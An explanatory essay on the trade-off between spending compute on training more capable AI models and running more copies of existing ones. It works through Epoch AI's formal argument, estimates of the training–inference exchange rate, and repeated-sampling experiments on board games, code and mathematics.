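# Training Larger Models or Running More Copies: How Each Use of Compute Adds to AI Capability

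## Two ways to use more computing power

Artificial intelligence runs on computing power, or compute, which comes from large collections of specialised chips. A developer that obtains more compute can run more copies of the AI model it already has or train a more capable one. The researcher Carl Shulman studies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He compared the two options while explaining this process in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. If an AI can substitute for a human worker, Shulman argued, then twice as many computers can run two instances of it, which can do different jobs, such as managing two machines or working on two design problems. But he said a developer can gain more by spending part of the compute on training larger AIs. He gave no figure for the extra gain.

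### Models, weights and copies

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that multiply the signals passing through the model. During training, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce text.

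A copy, or instance, is one running session of a trained model. One copy may be repairing a program while another drafts a contract. They share weights and differ only in the text they are working on. The weights are a file that doesn't change when the model runs, so a second copy needs more hardware but no second training run. According to *Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, leading developers commonly train a model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, but a few dozen are enough to run it. Those few dozen can serve many sessions at once. Because all copies use the same training, while each person has to be educated separately, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

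### How many copies one training run could pay for

The scale follows from comparing the number of operations in a training run with the number needed to generate a token. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts roughly 2N arithmetic operations for a forward pass, which runs one token through the model. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025), the report on an open model for writing code, explains. Training adds a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. This takes about 4N more operations, because the software has to calculate how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run, while generating a token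 takes about 2N. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) use the same approximations to weigh training against inference.

Dividing the cost of the run by the cost of a token gives

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

and the size of the model cancels. The compute that trained a model on D tokens can generate about 3D tokens with it, whether the model is large or small.

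Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. These round numbers follow a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Generating a token takes 2 × 10¹² operations, so the compute used for training could instead generate 60 trillion tokens. Over 100 days, that is about 6.9 million tokens a second, or roughly 139,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second continuously. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could in principle start running those copies the day after it finished. The essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* applied this reasoning to a year-long training run on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time. Assuming half of the chips' capacity went unused, it arrived at about 23 million tokens a second.

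Now suppose the developer doubles the cluster. The developer can then run 278,000 copies of the old model, or spend 100 days training a new model with twice the compute and then run that. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, the new model has 1.41 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. The doubled cluster can run about 196,000 copies of it, 29% fewer than of the old model, because each token takes more compute. Even ignoring the one-time 100 days of training, each new copy has to be worth 1.41 old ones for the new copies to be worth as much in total. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether doubling the training compute improves the model that much.

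### What the calculation leaves out

Counting operations makes running copies look more efficient than it is, because reading memory often limits their speed more than arithmetic does. A copy generates its tokens one at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory for each one. In the simplest case modeled by Erdil (2025) in *Inference economics of language models*, the time per token is either the time to read the weights or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. Sessions served in one batch share each read of the weights. With 16-bit weights, the two times are equal when the number of sessions equals the chip's operations per second divided by the bytes it can read per second. In a smaller batch, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

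Training largely avoids this problem because it processes whole passages at once. Inference can use much less of the chips' arithmetic capacity than training does. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that it uses only 5% to 30%. If the copies in the example reached a quarter of training's utilization, their number would fall from 139,000 to about 35,000. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) therefore prioritizes better memory and shorter delays on links between chips over more arithmetic capacity. Hardware is moving in that direction. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the same chips grew 2.6-fold.

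Long contexts increase the computation and memory each copy needs. The context is the text a copy is working from, and the 2N figure omits a term that grows with it. In the standard architecture that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, the ratio of the omitted term to 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). A trillion-parameter model with 100 layers would have a width of about 29,000, so the extra arithmetic would equal the 2N figure at around 350,000 tokens of context. Memory becomes a problem well before that. Each session keeps its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, so batching does not help. For this reason *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) classes this part of generation as limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. The prompts, files and search results a copy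 reads also use up part of the 60 trillion tokens.

Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a routing function sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so only some of the parameters are active for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, an example in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters in both training and inference, so it still cancels. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 3.3 billion active parameters out of 30.5 billion, trained on about 36 trillion tokens according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). By the 3D rule, its much smaller training run used enough compute to run about 250,000 copies on the same terms as before. The rule does not account for the memory needed to hold all the parameters, active or not, or for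 the irregular routing that makes such models harder to serve efficiently.

One copy of a model is also not equivalent to one human worker. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at a rate of about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, that output would match about 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. By the software measure, a copy generating 50 tokens a second does between half a workday and five workdays of human work every 24 hours, on tasks it can do.

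### Four uses of extra compute

Shulman's example of two instances doing two jobs is the simplest case. Output grows in proportion to the number of copies as long as there is separate work for them, and the copies don't need to interact. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each acting independently on unrelated tasks or, if needed, all working together as human colleagues would.

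Copies can also work together on a single problem. They can divide it into parts, or each can attempt the whole problem, which is called repeated sampling. Repeated sampling requires a way to choose among the answers, either a majority vote or a verifier, which is anything that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite for a program. Shulman expected early AI researchers to work together like this, with thousands of copies of a weak AI matching one human worker. Output need not grow in proportion to the number of copies, because once one attempt has solved the problem, further attempts add nothing.

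A developer can also let one copy think for longer. The copy writes out its reasoning step by step, and each step can build on the one before, while separate attempts can't build on each other. This takes time as well as compute, since writing a million tokens at 50 a second takes about five and a half hours. Adding chips shortens the wait only up to a certain number, beyond which the model writes more slowly. Erdil shows that spreading a model over more chips lets them read the weights faster but adds delay, because the chips must exchange results several times in every layer. In his mathematical model, that delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips.

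Training is the remaining use of compute, and the only one that changes the weights. The developer does it once, and every later copy benefits. Extra training can make a model more capable, or it can bring a smaller model up to the quality of a larger one, so that each copy takes less compute to run. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data until it reaches the same quality lowers the total compute for training and running the model by 17%.

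In practice, developers use compute for all four at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, with a larger share going to R&D the year before. In 2024, most of the R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Reinforcement learning involves both training a model and running many copies of it. A developer runs copies of the unfinished model on practice tasks, scores their attempts, and uses the scores to update the weights. Each token takes 2N operations to generate and up to 6N more to learn from. If the developer kept the best answer without updating the weights, the same attempts would be repeated sampling. Shulman's example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that generated its own training data by playing against itself. He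 expected language models to do something similar with code, by writing tests and then trying to write programs that pass them. All of this counts as training compute because it changes the model's weights.

### Two senses of "more capable"

Shulman's claim that training a better model gains more than running a second instance can mean two things. The better model may do the same kind of work more efficiently, such as by fixing more bugs per day or fixing the same number with fewer tokens. In that case, enough extra copies of the existing model can substitute for it. Or the better model may solve harder problems that no number of existing copies could solve.

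People confuse the two partly because repeated sampling can turn one into the other. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is one in a million and each of the 139,000 copies makes one attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 13%. If further training raises p to one in ten thousand, the same number of attempts is almost certain to produce a success. If p is one in a billion, the copies would need about 700 million attempts for an even chance, and someone would still have to recognise the right answer among them. Which problems count as "harder" therefore depends on the model, how many attempts a developer can run, and how easily it can check them.

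Epoch AI believes that such a boundary exists today, and that people can do many tasks that current AIs cannot do with any amount of inference compute. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* predicts that AI research will first be automated by a large quantity of mediocre thinking, but states in a note that this prediction assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. Without that assumption, according to the note, one could expect humans to dominate AI research until AIs finally "get it", and then AIs to take over by a huge margin.

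## A formal argument that doing both beats doing either

Shulman gave no figure for the extra gain from training. In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI derives one from two assumptions. T is the compute used once to train a model, I is the compute used to run it, and f(T, I) is the output, such as lines of code of a certain quality.

Epoch AI first assumes that output is proportional to inference compute, so doubling inference compute runs twice as many copies of the same model and doubles output. In symbols, f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute.

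It also assumes that a developer can replace training compute with inference compute at a fixed exchange rate, c, and keep the same output. Each factor of ten in training compute trades for c factors of ten in inference compute, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c) for any factor x. A model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute to match the original if c is 1, and a hundred times if c is 2.

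Now set x equal to T. Training compute falls to one unit, inference compute rises to I × T^c, and output stays the same. Because output is proportional to inference compute, it must equal g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant,

f(T, I) ∝ I × T^c

Doubling I alone doubles output, and doubling T alone multiplies it by 2^c. A developer with twice as many chips can double both, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or by 4 if c is 1. Output then grows by a larger factor than the inputs, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

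The formula also applies to the earlier example of the doubled cluster, where each copy of the new model had to be worth 1.41 old ones to break even. The formula implies that the new model gets 2^c times as much output from each unit of inference compute. Each new copy also uses 1.41 times as much compute, so it is worth 1.41 × 2^c old ones. Leaving aside the 100 days of training, the new model more than breaks even if c is above zero.

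### How training replaces inference

A developer can overtrain a small model, which means training it on extra data to match a larger one, as with Sardana and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs. Both methods reduce the compute needed to generate each token. Conversely, using more compute to run a weaker model, through longer reasoning or repeated sampling, can make up for its weakness.

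Roberts and colleagues calculated how much to overtrain a model when a developer plans to sample many answers from it. On a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts, though each is less likely to succeed. They fitted formulas to 106 small models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

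Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives estimates that depend on the direction of the trade. Saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two more orders of magnitude of inference compute, which makes c between 1 and 2. Saving one order of magnitude of inference compute takes one to two more orders of magnitude of training compute, which makes c between 0.5 and 1. The lower range applies to a developer with compute to spare, because it is training more. Each doubling of all its compute would then multiply output by 2.8 to 4.

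Later estimates of c for models trained to reason at length also fall on both sides of 1. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model needed about 14 times as many tokens to match the science test score of a model with ten times the training compute. The researcher Toby Ord's figures for reinforcement learning imply a c of 0.5, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind them thin.

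### Dividing the compute

Suppose c is 1, and a developer has one unit each of training and inference compute, with an output of 1. It then gets two more units. Spending both on copies gives an output of 3 × 1 = 3, spending both on training gives 1 × 3 = 3, and spending one on each gives 2 × 2 = 4. The gap widens as extra compute grows. With 18 extra units, spending them all on copies or all on training gives 19, while an even split gives 100.

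An even split is not always best. If c is 0.5, the same two extra units give 3 when spent on copies, 1.73 when spent on training and 2.83 when split evenly. To find the best split, let s be the share of total compute that goes to training. Output is then proportional to (1 − s) × s^c. A small increase in s raises the second factor at a proportional rate of c/s and lowers the first at a rate of 1/(1 − s). Output peaks where the two rates are equal, which gives

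s = c/(1 + c)

The best training share is therefore a half if c is 1, two-thirds if c is 2 and a third if c is 0.5. In the last case, the developer with four units in all should put 1.33 into training and 2.67 into inference, for an output of 3.08, only slightly more than the 3 it would get by adding only copies.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same rule by holding performance fixed and minimizing total compute. Suppose c is 1 and a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. It can raise training compute tenfold and cut inference compute tenfold without changing performance, which reduces the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

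The general proof starts from all the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same performance. At the combination with the smallest total, a small trade in either direction leaves the total unchanged, which happens only when T = c × I. Training's share is then c/(1 + c), as before. For example, if c is 2, a developer that divides 300 zettaFLOP evenly can raise training compute by 26% and cut inference compute by 37% with no change in performance, which lowers the total to about 283. If the developer instead starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same trade raises the total to about 315. The proof relies only on small trades around the developer's current position, so c need not be constant over a wide range.

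Getting c wrong reduces output only a little. An even split still gives 92% of the best possible output if c is 0.5, and 84% if c is 2. The best amounts of training and inference compute differ by more than a factor of ten only if c is below 0.1 or above 10. Epoch AI offered this as an explanation for the apparent coincidence that OpenAI was using similar amounts of compute for training and inference. The company was then generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, and training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

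*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the even split to forecast that inference compute will grow as fast as training compute, at around 2.3-fold a year, if developers keep the same balance and train large models as often as before. The essay's baseline for AI research effort works like the formula with c = 1. All progress in training goes into more efficient inference, a tenfold gain each year including better algorithms, and all new inference compute, which adds at least a further 2.5-fold, goes into running more AIs. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 25-fold a year.

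Developers' spending is only a loose check on the rule. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI divided its compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which would fit a c of 1. Anthropic's split is less even. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, but internal use includes inference.

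R&D compute is also much larger than T. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers. If OpenAI's 2024 proportion still held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of its compute and inference about 50%. That ratio would be optimal only if c were around 0.1. Counting experiments as training brings the ratio back to about 1, but the formula has no separate term for experiments, which improve the methods for training later models.

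### Limits on the trade

Epoch AI needs the fixed exchange rate to hold only while the ratio of T to I stays between two limits, so it doesn't have to assume that inference can replace any amount of training. Suppose c is 1, and the trade works as long as T is between one and four times I. A developer starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. It doubles training compute and halves inference compute, which leaves output at 1 and makes T four times I. It then runs four times as many copies, which raises output to 4. The developer now has two units of each, and the ratio has stayed within the limits throughout. Repeating both steps gives four units of each and an output of 16.

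If the trade has a lower limit k₁ and an upper limit k₂, each round multiplies both kinds of compute by h = (k₂/k₁)^(1/(1+c)) and output by h^(1+c). Epoch AI's derivation gives the exponent in h as 1 + c instead of 1/(1 + c). That would take the trade outside its limits, but correcting the exponent does not change the conclusion.

The argument also needs the trade to keep working as T grows, which it can't do forever. The formula implies that the inference compute needed for each token falls as training compute rises, but no computer can produce an original token with less than about one operation. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example uses 2 × 10¹² operations per token. If c is 1, 41 doublings of training compute would reduce that to less than one. Epoch AI therefore applies the argument only up to some ceiling on training compute, which depends on the product. Below the ceiling,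 a developer gets increasing returns for some number of doublings.

Practical limits arrive much sooner. Overtraining, for instance, runs into a limit in the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for a language model's prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and the other symbols on the right are constants. More data reduces only the last term. If N is so small that the first two terms exceed the target error, no amount of data will be enough. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that overtraining can cut inference compute about fivefold but requires 16 times the training compute. They did not expect combinations of techniques like the known ones to extend this tradeoff beyond three to four orders of magnitude.

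The exchange rate can also change as training proceeds. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model learns from examples of varying difficulty, a few of them very hard. At test time it gets k attempts at each case, and a perfect verifier accepts the case if any attempt is close enough. The share of cases that still fail is roughly proportional to k^−b. More training data raises b, so the same increase in k removes a larger share of the failures, until b reaches a ceiling that depends on how common very hard cases are.

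Cutting failures to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts if b is 0.5, but only ten times as many if b is 1. Levi therefore advises using compute for training until b is close to its ceiling and then for more attempts, instead of keeping a fixed split throughout. Simulations and tests on image labels and mathematics problems matched the predicted pattern, although language models are far more complicated than the linear model behind the theory.

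### Copies that repeat one another's work

Two copies of a model looking for a bug may find the same one, so output grows more slowly than the number of copies. Suppose output is still proportional to training compute but grows with the square root of inference compute, so that four times as many copies find only twice as many bugs. The developer with two extra units now gets an output of 1.73 by using both for copies, 2.83 by splitting them evenly and 3 by using both for training. The best division of all four units puts two-thirds into training and gives 3.08. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2.83, instead of the 4 it would be if output were proportional to each.

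Better models may duplicate work too, for example if there are only so many bugs worth finding. Suppose output grows with the square root of the whole product, I × T. Spending all the extra units on copies or all on training then gives 1.73, while an even split is still best at 2. But doubling all compute now only doubles output, so returns are no longer increasing.

The same reasoning applies when the square root is replaced with a general exponent p. If duplication affects only the number of copies, returns increase when p + c is above 1. If it affects all work equally, they increase when p × (1 + c) is above 1. Prices can reduce the gain in a similar way, because a developer that floods a market earns less for each unit of output. Epoch AI leaves this effect out.

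### More output or harder problems

The formula measures how much work a developer gets done, but it does not show that more copies can solve a problem the existing model can't. If the model never solves a problem, its output on that problem stays at zero however many copies run. A fixed exchange rate rules this case out. If c is 1, a model trained with a millionth of the compute could match the original by using a million times as much inference compute. Epoch AI assumes that such substitution works within limits, but the derivation is not evidence that it works for any particular task.

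*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, treats the amount of work and the range of possible tasks separately. Developers in it can use inference compute to run more digital workers on tasks that AI can already do. They can also use more of it per task, which extends the range of tasks, but only up to a maximum. The most demanding task within reach is one that would normally require training compute of

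T × m^(1/c)

where m is the largest useful increase in inference compute per task. In *GATE*'s example, T is 10³⁰ operations, m is 100 and c is 2, so the limit is 10³¹. The model can handle tasks that would normally need a model with up to ten times its training compute, at up to 100 times the inference cost. For anything harder, the developer has to train a better model, however many copies it can run.

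### An economy of AI-made chips

Epoch AI also worked out what increasing returns would mean if AIs could manufacture the chips they run on. In its simplified economy, chips are the only capital and never wear out. Let K be the number of chips. A fraction q of them train models, and the rest run copies that make more chips. All new chips join the stock, so

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

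The left-hand sides are the rates at which chips and training compute increase. If T were fixed, K would grow exponentially, by a constant percentage in each period. But training compute keeps accumulating, so each chip yields new chips at a rising rate and the percentage increases.

Epoch AI plots the case where c is 1, half the chips go to training, and K and T both start at 1. The exact solution at time t is then T = tan((t + π)/4) and K = (T² + 1)/2. The table compares this economy with one that starts from the same point but uses all its chips to make more chips and never trains a better model.

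| Chips | Time to reach, half training | Time to reach, none training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| 32 | 2.64 | 3.47 |
| 1,024 | 3.05 | 6.93 |

The economy that trains falls behind at first, because only half its chips are making more chips. It takes the lead between the third and fourth doublings, and under the equations its stock becomes infinite at t = π, or about 3.14. Each time K doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of about 2^(c/(1+c)), or 1.41 in this example, so growth is faster than exponential for any c above zero. Epoch AI gives the factor as 2^c, reasoning that T doubles whenever K does, but T grows more slowly than K.

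Ideas can have the same effect in an ordinary economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start from the replication argument that duplicating every worker and machine doubles output. A larger economy also does more research, and any number of factories can use the resulting ideas, so output more than doubles. Growth accelerates if the economy can turn its output into more of every input, which it can't do with human workers but could do with AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find that this holds even though ideas are becoming harder to find. In the chip economy, a model's weights take the place of ideas, since any number of copies can use them.

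The acceleration lasts only as long as additional training makes the AIs better at producing chips. After that, growth becomes exponential again, at the rate the economy has reached. Epoch AI calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including chips that never wear out and output proportional to the number of AI workers. Real factories also need energy, land and equipment, which Erdil and Besiroglu count among the possible bottlenecks. They give about even odds that the world will see widespread automation, followed by output growth of more than 30% a year, by the end of the century.

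## Experiments that trade training against inference

Epoch AI's argument takes the exchange rate c as given. To measure it, researchers train models with different amounts of compute, run each one with different amounts of inference compute, and look for combinations that perform equally well. The measured values run from about 0.6 to 2, so doubling training compute improves performance as much as multiplying inference compute by about 1.5 to 4. On some problems, the two cannot be traded at all.

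### What a higher success rate is worth

Many of these experiments use repeated sampling. With a success rate of q per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If q is 0.01%, 100 attempts have only a 1% chance, and it takes about 10,000 to reach 63%. If q is zero, no number of attempts will succeed.

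When the chance q that a single attempt succeeds is small, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds depends almost entirely on q × k. Training that raises q from 0.01% to 1% therefore helps as much as running a hundred times as many copies. Training helps far less on problems the model already solves half the time, because at least one of ten attempts at such a problem succeeds 99.9% of the time anyway.

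The exchange rate depends on how fast q rises with training. Suppose ten times the training compute raises q tenfold, so that the old model needs ten attempts to match one by the new model. If both models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the new model has 3.2 times as many parameters, so each of its attempts takes 3.2 times as much compute. The old model's ten attempts therefore use 3.2 times as much compute as the new model's one, which makes c 0.5. For c to be 1, q would have to rise 32-fold.

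### Measurements on a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) made the first careful measurement, using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, in which the network suggests moves and a tree search looks ahead through possible continuations. Each position in the search, called a node, requires one run of the network. Experimenters can change the number of nodes after training, so they can vary inference compute separately from training compute.

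Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them using about 700 million matches. On the 9 × 9 board, some snapshots also played with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search at the same playing strength, until the search was down to a single node. This makes c about 1.18.

Jones had expected inference to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggested that this happens because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The odds would be the same if each player drew a number of random values proportional to its compute and the highest value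 won. In Hex, at least, more compute may work much like more attempts at finding a good strategy.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment, and found that the rate at which training compute replaces search depends on the players' skill. Among weak players, one order of magnitude of training compute replaced slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search. Among strong players, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute replaced only 1.1 of search, which makes c about 0.7. Larger networks could not reach near-perfect play without more search, so the tradeoff did not extend to that level.

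### Thousands of attempts by language models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let language models make up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

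On a single problem with a success rate of q per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts rises steeply once k approaches 1/q. Coverage of a whole benchmark rises much more gradually. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the difference to a long tail of very hard problems and gives the general form, in which the negative logarithm of coverage falls as a power of k. For example, if the values of q were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one and one in a million, each tenfold increase in attempts would solve roughly another sixth of the problems.

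Brown and colleagues also compared models of several sizes from the same family. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curves had nearly the same shape, but those of better models lay further to the left. To reach any given coverage, a weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts a better model needed, which is consistent with a fixed exchange rate between model quality and number of attempts.

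The larger model was not always the better use of inference compute. An attempt by Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes almost nine times as much compute as one by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When both models had the same inference compute, the smaller one had higher coverage on school mathematics problems, the harder MATH benchmark and formal proofs. The larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

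Cost comparisons with commercial models gave a similar result. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These comparisons leave out the cost of training, which a customer doesn't pay separately.

All eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, failed every CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The q for each problem was therefore probably below 0.03%, though not necessarily zero. On MATH, however, one of the smaller Pythia models solved 0.27% of problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

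Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. Because Gemma-2B was trained differently, it solved some of the problems that thousands of copies of the largest Pythia model could not, with a sixth as many parameters.

### Finding the right answer

A rare correct answer helps a developer only if the developer can identify it. Proof checkers reliably identify correct proofs, and tests identify correct programs fairly well. For most other work, the developer has to rely on a majority vote among the answers or on a reward model, which is trained to score them.

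Brown and colleagues found that at least one of 100 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct on 82.9% of MATH problems, and at least one of 10,000 attempts was correct on 98.4%. But over the same range, the accuracy of the best method for selecting an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model did little better.

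Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them, so most of the correct answers were not lucky guesses. A better verifier would have had soundly reasoned solutions to choose from.

To be useful, a verifier needs a false-positive rate well below q, the chance that a single attempt is right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If q is 1%, about half the accepted answers are right. If q is 0.01%, only about 1% of them are, and making more attempts doesn't change this share. Training a better model raises q, so fewer attempts are needed and a less accurate verifier is good enough.

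More attempts can make the final answer worse. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which a judge scores k answers and favors the highest-scoring ones. With a perfect judge that always takes the top answer, the error falls in proportion to 1/k². If the judge's scoring is inaccurate enough, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger pool contains more answers that the judge scores too highly. The paper also reports an optimal number of samples in tests with real language models. In the mathematical model, the advantage of inference over more training data shrinks as tasks get harder.

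Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how verification affects the tradeoff for AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. When the system could test every program it wrote, they estimated that up to six orders of magnitude of extra inference compute could replace three of training compute. When it could submit only ten programs, performance leveled off, and 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced one of training. Testing every program let inference replace much more training compute, but not at a better rate, since each order of magnitude of training compute took two of inference instead of 1.45. They had little confidence in the first estimate, which extends the fitted curve to twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping even with perfect verification.

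Software tests are also imperfect verifiers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same program. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they checked, the tests rejected at least one solution known to be correct. The benchmarks also supply tests for every problem, while a programmer fixing a new bug may first have to write one.

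### A small model against one 14 times larger

Comparing models on inference compute alone leaves out the extra compute used to train the larger one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counted both training and inference compute. It compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of data. The larger model gave one answer to each MATH question, while the smaller one could use the compute saved on training for more inference on each question.

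How much it saved depends on how heavily people use the model. Let M be the ratio of the models' sizes and R the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime for each token of training data. Training and running the small model takes 6ND + 2NRD operations, and the large model takes M times as many. If the small model uses the whole difference for inference, its inference compute rises by a factor of

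M + 3(M − 1)/R

Snell and colleagues considered three values of R. The table shows the resulting factors for M = 14 and how low c must be for the small model to be the better choice. The last column comes from comparing the small model's increased inference compute with the large model's.

| Generated tokens per training token (R) | Increase in the small model's inference compute | The small model wins if c is below |
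|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258-fold | 1.10 |
| 0.79 | 63-fold | 0.57 |
| 22 | 16-fold | 0.05 |

Snell and colleagues measured difficulty by giving the small model 2,048 attempts at each question and sorting the questions into five groups by success rate. On the easiest questions, extra inference was the better use of compute even when R was 22, so c must have been close to zero. On intermediate questions, extra inference was generally better when R was low. On the hardest questions, it helped very little, and the larger model was the better choice.

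A single c for the whole benchmark would hide these differences and would depend on how many hard questions the benchmark contained.

Snell and colleagues used the small model's extra compute for revision and search as well as repeated sampling. They trained the model to revise its own answers, and trained a second model to score each step of a solution so that a search could drop unpromising solutions. Easy questions gained most from revising one answer many times. Harder questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, perhaps because the first approach was more often wrong. When they chose the method by question difficulty, 64 attempts did as well as the best of 256 independent ones.

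The comparison favored the small model in some ways. The larger model gave only one answer, although it could also have made several attempts. Snell and colleagues also left out the compute they used to estimate difficulty. However, they expected better inference methods to improve the small model's results further.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that, with a well-chosen search method, a model with 1 billion parameters scored higher than one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The best method depended on the problem's difficulty and on the reward model guiding the search. The reward model also had to be trained, so some of the system's ability came from training compute outside the small model.

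### Training a model for repeated sampling

Brown et al. and Snell et al. studied how best to use models that were already trained. Roberts et al. instead chose the numbers of parameters (N), training tokens (D) and attempts (k) together, given separate budgets for training and inference.

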